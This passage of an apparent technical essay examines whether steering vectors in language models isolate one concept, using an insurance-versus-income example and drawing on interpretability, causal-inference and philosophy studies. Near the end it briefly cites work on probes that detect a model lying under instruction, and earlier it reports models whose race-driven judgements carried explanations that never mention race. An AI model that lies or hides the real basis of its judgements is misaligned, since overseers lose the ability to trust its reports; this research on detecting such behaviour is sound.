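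All three have counterparts for patient profiles. Stating Luis's income in both profiles should mostly stop the model from inferring it, but the model might still infer his savings or chronic illnesses. A lottery could also decide his insurance, like the one Oregon used in 2008 to allocate places in its Medicaid programme. Luis would win in one profile and lose in the other. Everyone in the lottery would be on a low income, so the vector would describe the effect of insurance only for low earners. The model might also still infer other differences from whether he won. When Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery for subsidised childcare, winners and losers still pictured somewhat different employers, perhaps because winning suggested that there were many places.

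For some attributes this remedy may not exist. Dafoe and colleagues also repeated a study in which a welfare applicant was called either Emily or Latoya. Providing a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker reduced the differences in what respondents inferred from the two names, but respondents still inferred different childhood circumstances and chances of having another child. Dafoe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any random process that could assign a person's race independently of their background.

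Researchers seldom check what their respondents inferred. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) points out that most conjoint experiments, which vary several attributes at once, don't collect this information, perhaps because the extra questions could affect the main answer. This is less of a problem with a language model, because a researcher can ask about income in one run and about treatment in another.

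### Simulated customers

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper. They set the price of each of 40 grocery products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and had the model fill in facts that the price should not affect. As the price rose, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product, and a later expiry date.

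These inferences can change the result the researcher is trying to measure. Among about 1,000 human respondents, willingness to buy fell steadily as prices rose, but among the simulated shoppers it rose at first and then fell. A shopper who assumes that competing products are also expensive has less reason to refuse a high price.

Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product costs $6" could mean that someone set the price to $6 or that the price happens to be $6. In the notation of causal inference, the first reading corresponds to P(purchase | do(price)) and the second to P(purchase | price). Most training text records prices that nobody set at random, so a model could easily use the second reading when the researcher meant the first. "Luis has no health insurance" has the same ambiguity.

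Adding details to the prompt, first 14 demographic variables and then a growing number of psychological ones, reduced the simulation's error at first but later increased it. In the Coca-Cola example, once the prompt stated a competing price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than that. Real shoppers don't focus on one number so consistently. An insurance researcher who writes an income into every profile could likewise make the model treat income as more important than it otherwise would.

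A prompt that explained how the price had been randomised worked better. It reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397, and every other tested model's error by between 1% and more than 60%. But it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Evidence from clinical models

Survey and shopping experiments measure answers, not activations. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on activations in a medical setting in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They prompted OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given condition, without specifying the patient's gender or race.

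| Condition | Group | Share of the model's patients | Share of US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Female | 98% | 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Female | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black | 69% | 38% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian | 74% | 21% |

The language model gets the direction of each association right but greatly exaggerates its size. So the realistic Bayesian model could underestimate how much income a language model infers from insurance, and even the small association between insurance and rural residence could be large in a language model.

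Ahsan and colleagues then changed the patient's gender inside the model with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. They took the output of one layer's feed-forward part (which processes each token separately) for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and used it to replace the corresponding output for the last part of the condition's name. This had little effect at normal strength, but at twice that strength or more, every description was of a man. In their example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, 42, becomes Mr. John Smith, 45, with much the same medical history. The text remained fluent, but the patients' jobs or incomes could have changed without making it less fluent, so this is limited evidence that the patch changed only gender.

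Patching one layer had a weaker effect on race than on gender, and patching several neighbouring layers worked better, which suggests that the model's representation of race is more spread out.

To see whether these changes affect clinical judgements, Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety and replaced the gendered words with "patient". They then patched in a gender or a race and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for female than for male patients, and 8.25 points more often for Black than for white patients. Stating the attribute in the prompt instead gave differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. The race patch might carry more than the word "Black" does, but the 8.25-point difference varied by 5.8 points across four phrasings of the question, so the gap between patching and prompting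 could be noise.

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) gives a more direct example of a direction that mixes attributes. Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders that others had trained on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder has about 16,000 features, or latents. Ahsan and Wallace searched for the latents that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

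In each model, the best predictor was a latent that responds to phrases such as "African-American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension in the smaller model. Less defensibly, the smaller model's latent also responds to "incarcerated", cocaine use and gunshot wounds from an altercation with the police.

Ahsan and Wallace then raised this latent while the models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Raising a latent for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively, although both latents made the models name the intended race in at least 80% of answers. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

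An unbalanced extraction set can't have created this mixture, because Ahsan and Wallace didn't compute the latent by subtracting labelled groups. They used the labels only to choose it from existing features. It is unclear how the mixture arose. The model might infer race from incarceration, the two directions might overlap, or the autoencoder might have merged two features that often occur together. The belligerence result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

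### Superposition and correlated features

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions: each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and some decoder can still recover every feature almost exactly.

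For example, three directions of length 1 can fit in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two features are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear at half strength. This arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together.

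This standard account treats overlap as noise that training tries to minimise, so insurance and income would overlap no more than any other two concepts. The account assumes uncorrelated features, and Prieto and colleagues found a different pattern when they dropped that assumption. They trained autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. The network had to compress each list into far fewer numbers (between 200 and 1,000 in the main examples) and then reconstruct it.

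Words that occur together received similar directions. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The encoder adds up one fixed direction per word and can't draw inferences from context, so the overlap comes from the directions themselves. Adding "December" to a passage without "Christmas" still moves the passage's encoding towards the "Christmas" direction.

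How much the features cluster depends on training. Clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sharing directions among correlated features allows smaller weights. Developers commonly use weight decay for language models too, so a model's insurance and income directions could plausibly overlap. However, an autoencoder that reproduces lists of words is very different from a language model that reads patient profiles.

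The overlaps seem to depend more on the data than on the particular training run. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), small networks represented 90 classes in 30 dimensions, with ten training runs for each type of data. The angles between classes had a correlation across runs of only 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 when the inputs had global correlations. Retraining a model on the same text might therefore reproduce much the same overlaps.

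An attribute may not have a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that some quantities lie along curves in activation space. Income is a quantity, so f_inc could be a straight-line approximation to a curve.

In a language model, the same correlations in the training text can produce both learned inferences and overlapping directions. To tell them apart, one can state the same income in both of Luis's profiles. If the income component of the vector disappears, the model had been inferring his income. If it stays, overlap is the more likely explanation, although Dafoe and colleagues' results suggest that some inference can persist despite an explicit statement.

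### The causal inner product

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) emphasises that whether two directions overlap also depends on how one measures angles. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that word. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation and halving the first coordinate of every word vector would leave all the scores, and so all the outputs, unchanged. But it would turn the perpendicular activation directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. We therefore can't determine from the model's outputs alone which angle is right.

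Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a way to choose. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense as an output. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that makes every separable pair perpendicular. Their version replaces the ordinary dot product u·w with

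⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w

where u and w are concept directions among the word vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. If both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.45, but their causal inner product is zero. The formula discounts an overlap that merely reflects how word vectors vary in general.

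Park and colleagues use this geometry to connect each concept's direction among the word vectors to a steering vector for activations. Adding one concept's steering vector should then leave every concept separable from it unchanged.

The guarantee covers only separable concepts because other concepts can't vary independently. A word can be both French and feminine, for example, but it can't be both French and Russian. Pushing an output from English towards French therefore also changes how likely it is to be Russian, and no choice of inner product can prevent that.

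Two concepts can be separable and still be correlated. Some poor people have insurance and some rich people don't, so insurance and income are separable, and a true causal inner product would make their directions perpendicular. The formula with Σ may not achieve this in a real model. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result about perpendicular directions, but only for concepts that are separated in a graph of how concepts depend on one another. The proof also assumes that every combination of concepts has nonzero probability and that the model has learned certain probabilities exactly. Insurance and income depend on each other, so the result probably doesn't cover them.

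Park and colleagues' approach also has practical limits. Their method estimates concepts from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that concepts like truthfulness do not correspond to specific pairs. The theory describes the model's final activations and output words, whereas researchers often steer at middle layers.

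The empirical support is weaker than it first appeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, so finding the same for separable concepts is a weak test. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, found the predicted pattern in places where it should not occur. An inner product near zero between insurance and income would therefore be weak evidence that a model represents them separately. A clearly nonzero inner product is more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats structured departures from zero as a sign that two concepts remain associated.

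### Concepts that overlap by rule or definition

Medicaid and low income overlap partly because the law ties eligibility to income. In states that expanded the programme under the Affordable Care Act, most adults under 65 qualify with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. In most other states, including Luis's Texas, adults without dependent children or a disability generally can't qualify however little they earn. A federal law passed in 2025 also requires many adults in the expansion group to show 80 hours a month of work or a similar activity. States must start applying this requirement by January 2027 unless they receive an extension. Employment will then be part of the eligibility rule too, but a model trained on older text may not represent that.

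If the researcher labels profiles by type of coverage, the rule produces large income gaps. With equal numbers of people in the survey's four income groups, about 80% of people with public coverage have incomes below twice the poverty level, compared with about 30% of those with private coverage. Public coverage is broader than Medicaid, so the gap for Medicaid alone could be larger. For adults who qualify through the expansion, one cell of the table is nearly empty, because a surgeon with a full salary doesn't qualify.

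Ahsan and colleagues tested this kind of overlap with prostate cancer. Instead of an activation from the word "Male", they patched in one from the word "prostate" in a prompt about a patient with prostate cancer. When they scaled it up, every patient with the target condition became male. The patch also worked outside medicine, on 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because" that the model had continued with a female pronoun. With the patch, the model continued 25 of them with a male pronoun, and the last one switched at a higher strength. Maleness is part of what the model represents for prostate cancer, and a prostate cancer vector without it would arguably be worse.

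Attributes also co-vary when one category contains another. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the theory of linear representations to more than 900 concepts related in this way. Every mammal is an animal, so a vector that makes an output more mammal-like should also make it more animal-like. Similarly, everyone who has Medicaid has insurance.

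### What a balanced extraction set can remove

Suppose that f_ins has an income component of 0.1 because the two directions overlap. Suppose also that the model infers income as the survey figures imply whenever a profile does not state it. The amount of f_inc in the insurance vector then depends on how the researcher writes the profiles:

| Profiles | Gap in stated income | Inferred income | Overlap | Total |
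|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income stated, 70% high earners among insured and 30% among uninsured | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Identical pairs, income not stated | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Income stated, equal shares of high earners | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Balancing fully removes only the gap in what the texts state. If the profiles state income explicitly, balancing also prevents most inferences about income. Matched pairs that mention only insurance leave the model able to infer income, so they are a worse design than they look. The zeros in the inferred-income column are probably optimistic, and the model could still infer other attributes that the profiles leave out.

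Balancing the dataset can't change the overlap between directions, because that overlap is in the model. When a rule links two concepts, the researcher can't find real patients with every combination of them. She could invent a surgeon who earns a full salary and has Medicaid, but the model's activations might reflect the contradiction, or an inference that the surgeon has just lost his job. It is better to compare enrolled and unenrolled people who all qualify for Medicaid.

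## What it means for a vector to be specific

The profile designs at the end of the previous section gave insurance vectors with income components of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.10. It is tempting to call the last vector the most specific and therefore the best. Whether it is depends on the vector's purpose, because "specific to insurance" can mean at least three things:

- A vector is specific in content if it points along the target's direction and no other, so that v is a multiple of f_ins.
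- It is specific in its answers if adding it changes the model's answers to questions about insurance and leaves its answers about income, education and everything else as they were.
- It is specific in its effect if adding it changes the model's output exactly as changing the patient's insurance, and nothing else, would.

An invented example shows that a vector can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the later layers compute three results from an activation's insurance and income coordinates. The answer to "Is he insured?" has weights (1, 0). The answer to "Is he well paid?" has weights (0.2, 1), because the model treats insurance as weak evidence of good pay. The recommended number of follow-up visits has weights (1, 0.5). Suppose also that editing Luis's profile to give him insurance, with his wage stated, moves the activation by exactly f_ins = (1, 0).

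| Vector added | Insurance answer | Income answer | Follow-up visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the insurance direction | +1 | +0.2 | +1 |
| (1, −0.2), tuned to leave the income answer alone | +1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| (1, 0.4), the difference in means | +1 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

The insurance direction is specific in content and in effect, but not in its answers, because the model infers income from insurance. The tuned vector is specific only in its answers. Cancelling the income inference requires a negative income component, which makes the model recommend slightly too few visits. The difference in means is not specific in any of these senses.

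Specific content doesn't guarantee a specific effect either. Adding f_ins at double strength would make the model recommend two extra visits, which no edit to Luis's insurance would do. And if insurance interacts with income, so that it moves high earners by f_ins + f_int, then adding f_ins alone has the wrong effect on them because it leaves out f_int.

Answers are the easiest of the three to check, since a researcher can ask the model about each attribute, but an unchanged answer can mislead. If Luis's profile states his wage, the model could answer a question about his pay using those words. A vector with a large income component might then alter his follow-up plan without changing that answer.

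### Confounders and mediators

The phrase "and nothing else" in the definition of a specific effect is hard to define precisely. Insurance and money affect each other, and it matters which one is affecting the other.

A confounder affects both the target and the outcome. Income is one, because better-paid jobs more often come with insurance and better-paid people can afford more care anyway:

insurance ← income → care

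A mediator lies on a path from the target to the outcome. Savings are one, because losing insurance can use them up, and people with no savings put off care:

insurance → savings → care

In both diagrams, insurance also affects care directly. The diagrams don't form a circle once each variable has a date, since last year's income can affect this year's insurance, which can affect next year's savings.

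Some evidence supports the second diagram. In *Prevalence and Risk Factors for Medical Debt*, people who became uninsured between 2017 and 2019 had 1.63 times the odds of newly acquiring medical debt (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.14), after adjustment for baseline characteristics and falls in income. Something else could have caused both the loss of cover and the debt. *The burden of out of pocket costs and medical debt* cites earlier findings that uninsured families with medical debt have used up savings or gone without food, heat or rent.

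Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, warn that regression studies frequently treat mediators as confounders, which hides the pathways that produce a disparity. In their analysis, insurance is a mediator between racial group and medical spending, so an attribute's role depends on the question. Kaufman and Kaufman (2001), in *Assessment of Structured Socioeconomic Effects on Health*, argue that the usual adjustments for finding the "independent" effect of education or income can fail when the socioeconomic variables affect one another.

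### Direct and total effects

Let Y(i, s) be the care Luis gets with insurance status i (1 if insured, 0 if not) and savings s. Let S(i) be the savings he would have with that status. Then

controlled direct effect = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), with savings fixed at some level s

natural direct effect = Y(1, S(0)) − Y(0, S(0))

total effect = Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0))

Both direct effects are defined with savings held fixed, so savings can't respond to insurance. For the controlled direct effect, savings are fixed at a chosen level, and for the natural direct effect, at the level they would have had without insurance. The total effect is defined with savings free to respond.

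*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains the direct effects using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The controlled direct effect of sex in mathematics is how much the admission rate would change if everyone applied to that department and only the sex on their forms were changed. For the natural direct effect, applicants choose their own departments and again only the sex on the form changes.

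The same distinction applies to steering vectors. To keep it simple, combine income and savings into one attribute, finances, with direction f_fin. Suppose the familiar gap of 0.4 has two sources: 0.3 arises because better-off people are more likely to get insurance, and 0.1 because insurance protects people's money. The right vector then depends on the question:

| Question | What changes along with insurance | Vector |
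|---|---|---|
| What would the model advise if Luis had insurance and the same finances? | Nothing | f_ins |
| What would it advise after he had been insured for several years? | Whatever insurance itself changes | f_ins + 0.1 f_fin |
| What would it advise for a typical insured patient? | Everything that differs between the groups | f_ins + 0.4 f_fin |

The ordinary difference in means is right only for the last question, which is about association rather than the effect of insurance. Balancing the profiles on finances gives f_ins, which is right for the direct effect but removes too much for the total effect. Deciding how much of the 0.4 to keep requires evidence from outside the profiles, such as records of people who won or lost a Medicaid lottery, taken a few years later. Because winners were chosen by chance, the two groups' finances would have been similar before the lottery, so a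 later difference would reflect its consequences.

The researcher in the running example wants to change only Luis's insurance, so she needs the direct effect, and any information about finances in the vector is contamination for her. Someone using the model to simulate ten years of expanded Medicaid would need the total effect.

### Why a vector should isolate its concept

The case for isolation is an argument about evidence:

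1. A steering experiment supports a claim about insurance only if insurance accounts for the change in the output.
2. If the vector also moves other attributes, they could account for some or all of that change.
3. It is possible to move insurance without moving the others.
4. So a vector that supports claims about insurance should move insurance alone.

An engineer who only wants to change the model's output can reject premise 1. She may care more about Belrose's guarantee that a difference in means pushes the model's concept in the right direction than about what else the vector changes. Researchers who draw conclusions about a concept can't reject the premise so easily.

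Premise 3 is more controversial. The corresponding assumption in causal modelling is modularity, which means that one can intervene on each variable separately without changing any others except its effects. Several philosophers and social scientists deny that modularity holds for race and sex.

### Concepts made partly of their associations

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race is a bundle of elements that researchers can separate. A summary on Wasow's web page (2015), *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. Sen and Wasow propose two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a name, and the other compares members of the same group who differ in an element that could be changed. On their view, separate steering vectors for neighbourhood,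 language and socioeconomic status would be preferable to a single race vector.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a more radical objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The standard experiment treats race as something one could change in an otherwise identical person. In her view, this reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a distinctive name. These signs matter because of a long history of slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs, and they affect how people interpret everything else about a person. So two candidates who differ only in a racial sign are not otherwise identical in the way the experiment requires.

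Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this into an argument against modularity by distinguishing causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. Hydrogen is a constituent of water rather than a cause of it. Removing one hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a different substance rather than water with one property changed.

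Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. An individual Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic. But suppose that all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a Jewish temple. A causal diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" implies that the category would stay the same and only one of its effects would change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think "Catholic" would have become a different category. They believe that sex, as a social status, works the same way, and that the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means to be a man in our society.

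If they are right, balancing can go too far. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses Kohler-Hausmann's example of a faulty test for sex discrimination, in which a man and a woman attend a job interview in the same dress. Their clothing matches, but an interviewer is unlikely to see the man as the woman's male counterpart. A gender vector computed from profiles with identical clothes, jobs and hobbies could have the same flaw.

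### Replies to the objection

One reply, from Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the effect of perceived race instead, since an experimenter can change what a decision-maker believes about someone's race. Weinberger finds this too narrow. An employer's perception can explain why a candidate was rejected, but not how earlier discrimination left the candidate with fewer qualifications.

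Weinberger replies that a socially constructed category can still be distinct from its signs. Authentic paintings cost more than perfect forgeries by social convention. But being authentic is different from having a certificate, and one can test the effect of authenticity on price by presenting a genuine painting as a forgery. Similarly, an experimenter can replace the name on a black applicant's résumé with one the applicant would plausibly have if white. The applicant's race hasn't changed, but the employer receives the signal they would have received if it were different.

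This works best when the signal is isolated, as on a résumé. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version with the candidates' genders swapped. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, partly because he smiled so much. People judge a smile differently in men and women, so a fairer comparison might have to change the smiles too, and then other gestures, and it isn't obvious where to stop. Weinberger accepts that a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning when the list of signals is open-ended. The proposal also cannot be used to separate race from class.

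Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that one can't change race without changing its constituents, but deny that this rules out causal claims about race. For example, a bird might peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, for instance from crimson to cyan, but the colour still causes the pecking because every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect. Mossé and colleagues treat race the same way, as a summary of more detailed attributes, and put the summary and the details in separate causal models.

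The summary is good only if different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect. This may not be true of race, since changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé could affect callbacks differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding which attributes belong to race, and how to combine their effects, involves moral judgement as well as facts.

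This reply seems the most useful for steering vectors. It allows a broad gender vector, provided the researcher lists the attributes she counts as part of gender and excludes the rest. She can then check whether a vector for gendered names and a vector for gendered occupations affect a decision differently. If they do, the effect of a vector that combines them depends on how much of each the extraction set contains.

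### Deliberately broad vectors

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) include such associations on purpose. They steer models along gender and race vectors to see whether decisions such as credit ratings change. For gender, they extract vectors from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. For race, they use texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They want the vectors to capture both explicit markers, such as pronouns, and associations the model learned in training, such as stereotyped traits and occupations.

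Their reason is that a model can discriminate without any explicit mention of a group, by responding to attributes that correlate with it. An auditor who only swaps "he" for "she" could miss this, and no auditor can list every word that hints at gender. (In several of their tests, steering did indicate much more bias than changing the prompt.)

This is a good reason to use a broad vector for finding possible bias, but breadth makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the gender vector contains a component for being a nurse rather than an engineer. A model that ignored gender but considered an applicant's job would then change its credit ratings under steering, and the audit would count this as sensitivity to gender. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether a lender may consider occupation, which we can't learn from the vector. The race vector has a similar problem, because texts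 in the two dialects could also differ in formality.

### Does the objection apply to insurance?

Insurance is a legal status that can change while income stays the same. Many young Americans lose cover under a parent's plan when they turn 26, and nearly everyone qualifies for Medicare at 65, but neither birthday by itself changes anyone's wages. In a country that insures everybody, being insured is not associated with income, yet it is recognisably the same status. Catholicism without Mass would be much harder to recognise as Catholicism. Premise 3 therefore holds for insurance in general, though not for Medicaid, where low income is often part of the eligibility rule.

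Some financial content belongs to the concept of insurance. Having insurance means someone else pays part of certain medical bills, so a vector that contained no information about the ability to pay for care would no longer represent insurance. But a high wage is a separate attribute, because we can write a profile in which an insurer pays for Luis's scan while his wage stays the same.

Mossé and colleagues cite Taylor's theory that a person's race consists partly of social conditions that correlate with appearance and ancestry, including employment, housing and insurance. On that theory, an insurance component in a race vector could be part of the concept of race. A race component in an insurance vector would still be contamination, because race is not part of what it means to be insured.

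The strongest argument for a broad insurance vector is that "uninsured" is also a social label. Clinicians, and models trained on what people write, may associate it with poverty, insecure work or missed appointments. A researcher studying that stereotype has good reason to keep those associations in the vector, but "stereotype of the uninsured" would then be a more accurate name than "insurance".

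## Tests on the vector and the activations

A researcher can check what a vector contains without generating any text, using only the vector, some labelled profiles and the model's activations on them. Each of these checks can pass a contaminated vector, and some can also fail a clean one. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from the 1,000 profiles in which 70% of insured and 30% of uninsured patients have high incomes, so the insurance vector is f_ins + 0.4 f_inc.

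### Cosine with other concept vectors

The quickest check is to compute a vector for a suspected contaminant, such as income, and take its cosine with the insurance vector. In the 1,000 profiles this cosine was 0.69, although the true directions are perpendicular. If the researcher computes the income vector from separate profiles, in which rich and poor patients are insured equally often, she gets f_inc alone and the cosine falls to 0.37. If she balances the insurance profiles too, the cosine falls to zero. A high cosine may therefore come entirely from the correlation between the attributes in the extraction sets.

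Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured this effect in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli computed difference-in-means vectors for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise, using the same ten speakers for all four. Kuli then built each vector from half of the speakers and compared it with vectors from the other half. About a third of the similarity between emotions disappeared, which Kuli attributes to the shared voices. (Vectors from five speakers are also noisier, which lowers a cosine by itself, so a third could be an overestimate.)

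The split also gives a realistic upper limit for the cosines. The anger vectors from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. A different emotion was therefore almost as close as the same emotion in other voices, although 0.60 would look like a moderate overlap without that comparison. Sadness was much more distinct. An emotion classifier gave speech steered towards sadness 145% of the score it gave real sad speech. Speech steered towards anger got only 25% of the score for real anger, and the classifier rated it as more happy than angry. The most distinct vector by cosine was also the one that worked best, but four emotions are only weak evidence that this holds in general.

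*From Stories to Features* (2026) uses split halves on a much larger scale, with vectors for 1,036 concepts in three models. For every concept, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the vector's direction. This is good evidence that the vectors are distinct, but not that each isolates one concept. If the researcher splits her profiles at random, both halves have the same income gap, so both give f_ins + 0.4 f_inc, and the cosine between their vectors is close to 1. Kuli's split is more informative because the two halves differ in the suspected contaminant.

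A low cosine is not conclusive either. Braun's vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same in two models for five traits. So an insurance vector could have a low cosine with an income vector and still change how the model treats income.

### Held-out classification

For this test, the researcher takes the dot product of the vector with the activations from new profiles, sets a cut-off halfway between the two group averages, and counts how many profiles fall on the correct side. New profiles help detect a vector that fits only the noise in its extraction set. But they usually come from the same source and have the same income gap. A direction that represents only income, not insurance, still sorts 700 of the 1,000 profiles correctly.

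Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how far a classifier can get without the concept. They worked with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Collect 50 further images that contain no horse but that the probe labels as horses.
3. Train a second probe to tell those 50 images from ordinary images without horses.

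The second probe's training data contained no horses. But when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested probes trained this way on the real concepts, the probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, two related objects. The ordinary probe for cars seemed to respond partly to roads and vegetation.

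The 0.62 probably overstates the problem. The first probe chose the images for the second, so the two would resemble each other to some extent whatever the first had learned. Some of the images may also have contained things that really look like a horse. The 74% is harder to dismiss, because it means a probe can reach a respectable accuracy without any examples of the concept.

A contaminated vector can even be more accurate than a pure one. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the effect of insurance. The pure direction f_ins then sorts 69.1% of the profiles correctly, while f_ins + 0.4 f_inc sorts 70.2%, because income helps to predict insurance when the insurance signal is noisy. A researcher who tries several layers or methods and keeps the most accurate vector may therefore be selecting for income.

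### Conflict cases

Testing the vector only on insured low earners and uninsured high earners rules out the income-only direction, which gets all 300 of these profiles wrong, but not a vector that includes some income. The vector f_ins + 0.4 f_inc gets them all right, since insured low earners score 1, uninsured high earners score 0.4, and the cut-off is 0.7.

A vector can get that perfect result and still contain some of f_inc. If the vector is f_ins + w f_inc, then without noise it sorts every conflict case correctly when w is below 1 and every one incorrectly when w is above 1. The test therefore shows which attribute dominates, but a vector with w = 0.9 scores the same as one with w = 0.

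Comparing average scores is more informative than counting mistakes. In the ordinary cases, insured high earners score 1.4 more than uninsured low earners. In the conflict cases, insured low earners score only 0.6 more than uninsured high earners. Half the difference between these two gaps is 0.4, which is w.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests truth probes on three datasets of conflict cases. True statements tend to be the less likely text in the first dataset, to contradict what the model's assigned persona believes in the second, and to go against the model's instructions in the third. Each suspected attribute needs its own dataset, because cases where insurance and income conflict do not test for education.

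Sometimes there are no conflict cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. If a model lies whenever its instructions tell it to and never otherwise, a probe that detects the instruction is exactly as accurate as a probe that detects the lie. One option is to hold the target constant. In one of the paper's controls, the responses stated no value, so lying could not vary, but probes could still distinguish deceptive instructions from honest ones. The researcher could likewise score only uninsured patients. Any difference between the rich and poor patients' scores, here 0.4, can't come from insurance status.

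The paper also recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its scores beside those of retrained probes. In the insurance example, a vector recomputed from the conflict cases alone would be f_ins − f_inc. It would sort those cases perfectly, but that result would not be evidence about the original vector.

### Regressing the scores on every attribute

A regression extends the comparison of averages to any number of attributes. The researcher computes the dot product v·h(x) for each new profile and regresses it on insurance, income, education and residence together. If activations are sums of separate contributions, then

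v·h(x) = constant + Σ (v·f_k) a_k(x) + noise

so the coefficient of each attribute estimates v·f_k, which is how much that attribute moves the score. For f_ins + 0.4 f_inc the coefficients are 1 for insurance and 0.4 for income.

The regression has to include all the attributes at once, or omitted-variable bias returns. With income as the only predictor, even the pure direction f_ins gets an income coefficient of 0.4 and wrongly fails the test.

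The test can also pass a vector that it should fail. If none of the test profiles mention income, the model may infer it from insurance, and the regression will count the effect of that inference as part of the effect of insurance. The test profiles should therefore state each attribute and include enough conflict cases to separate the coefficients.

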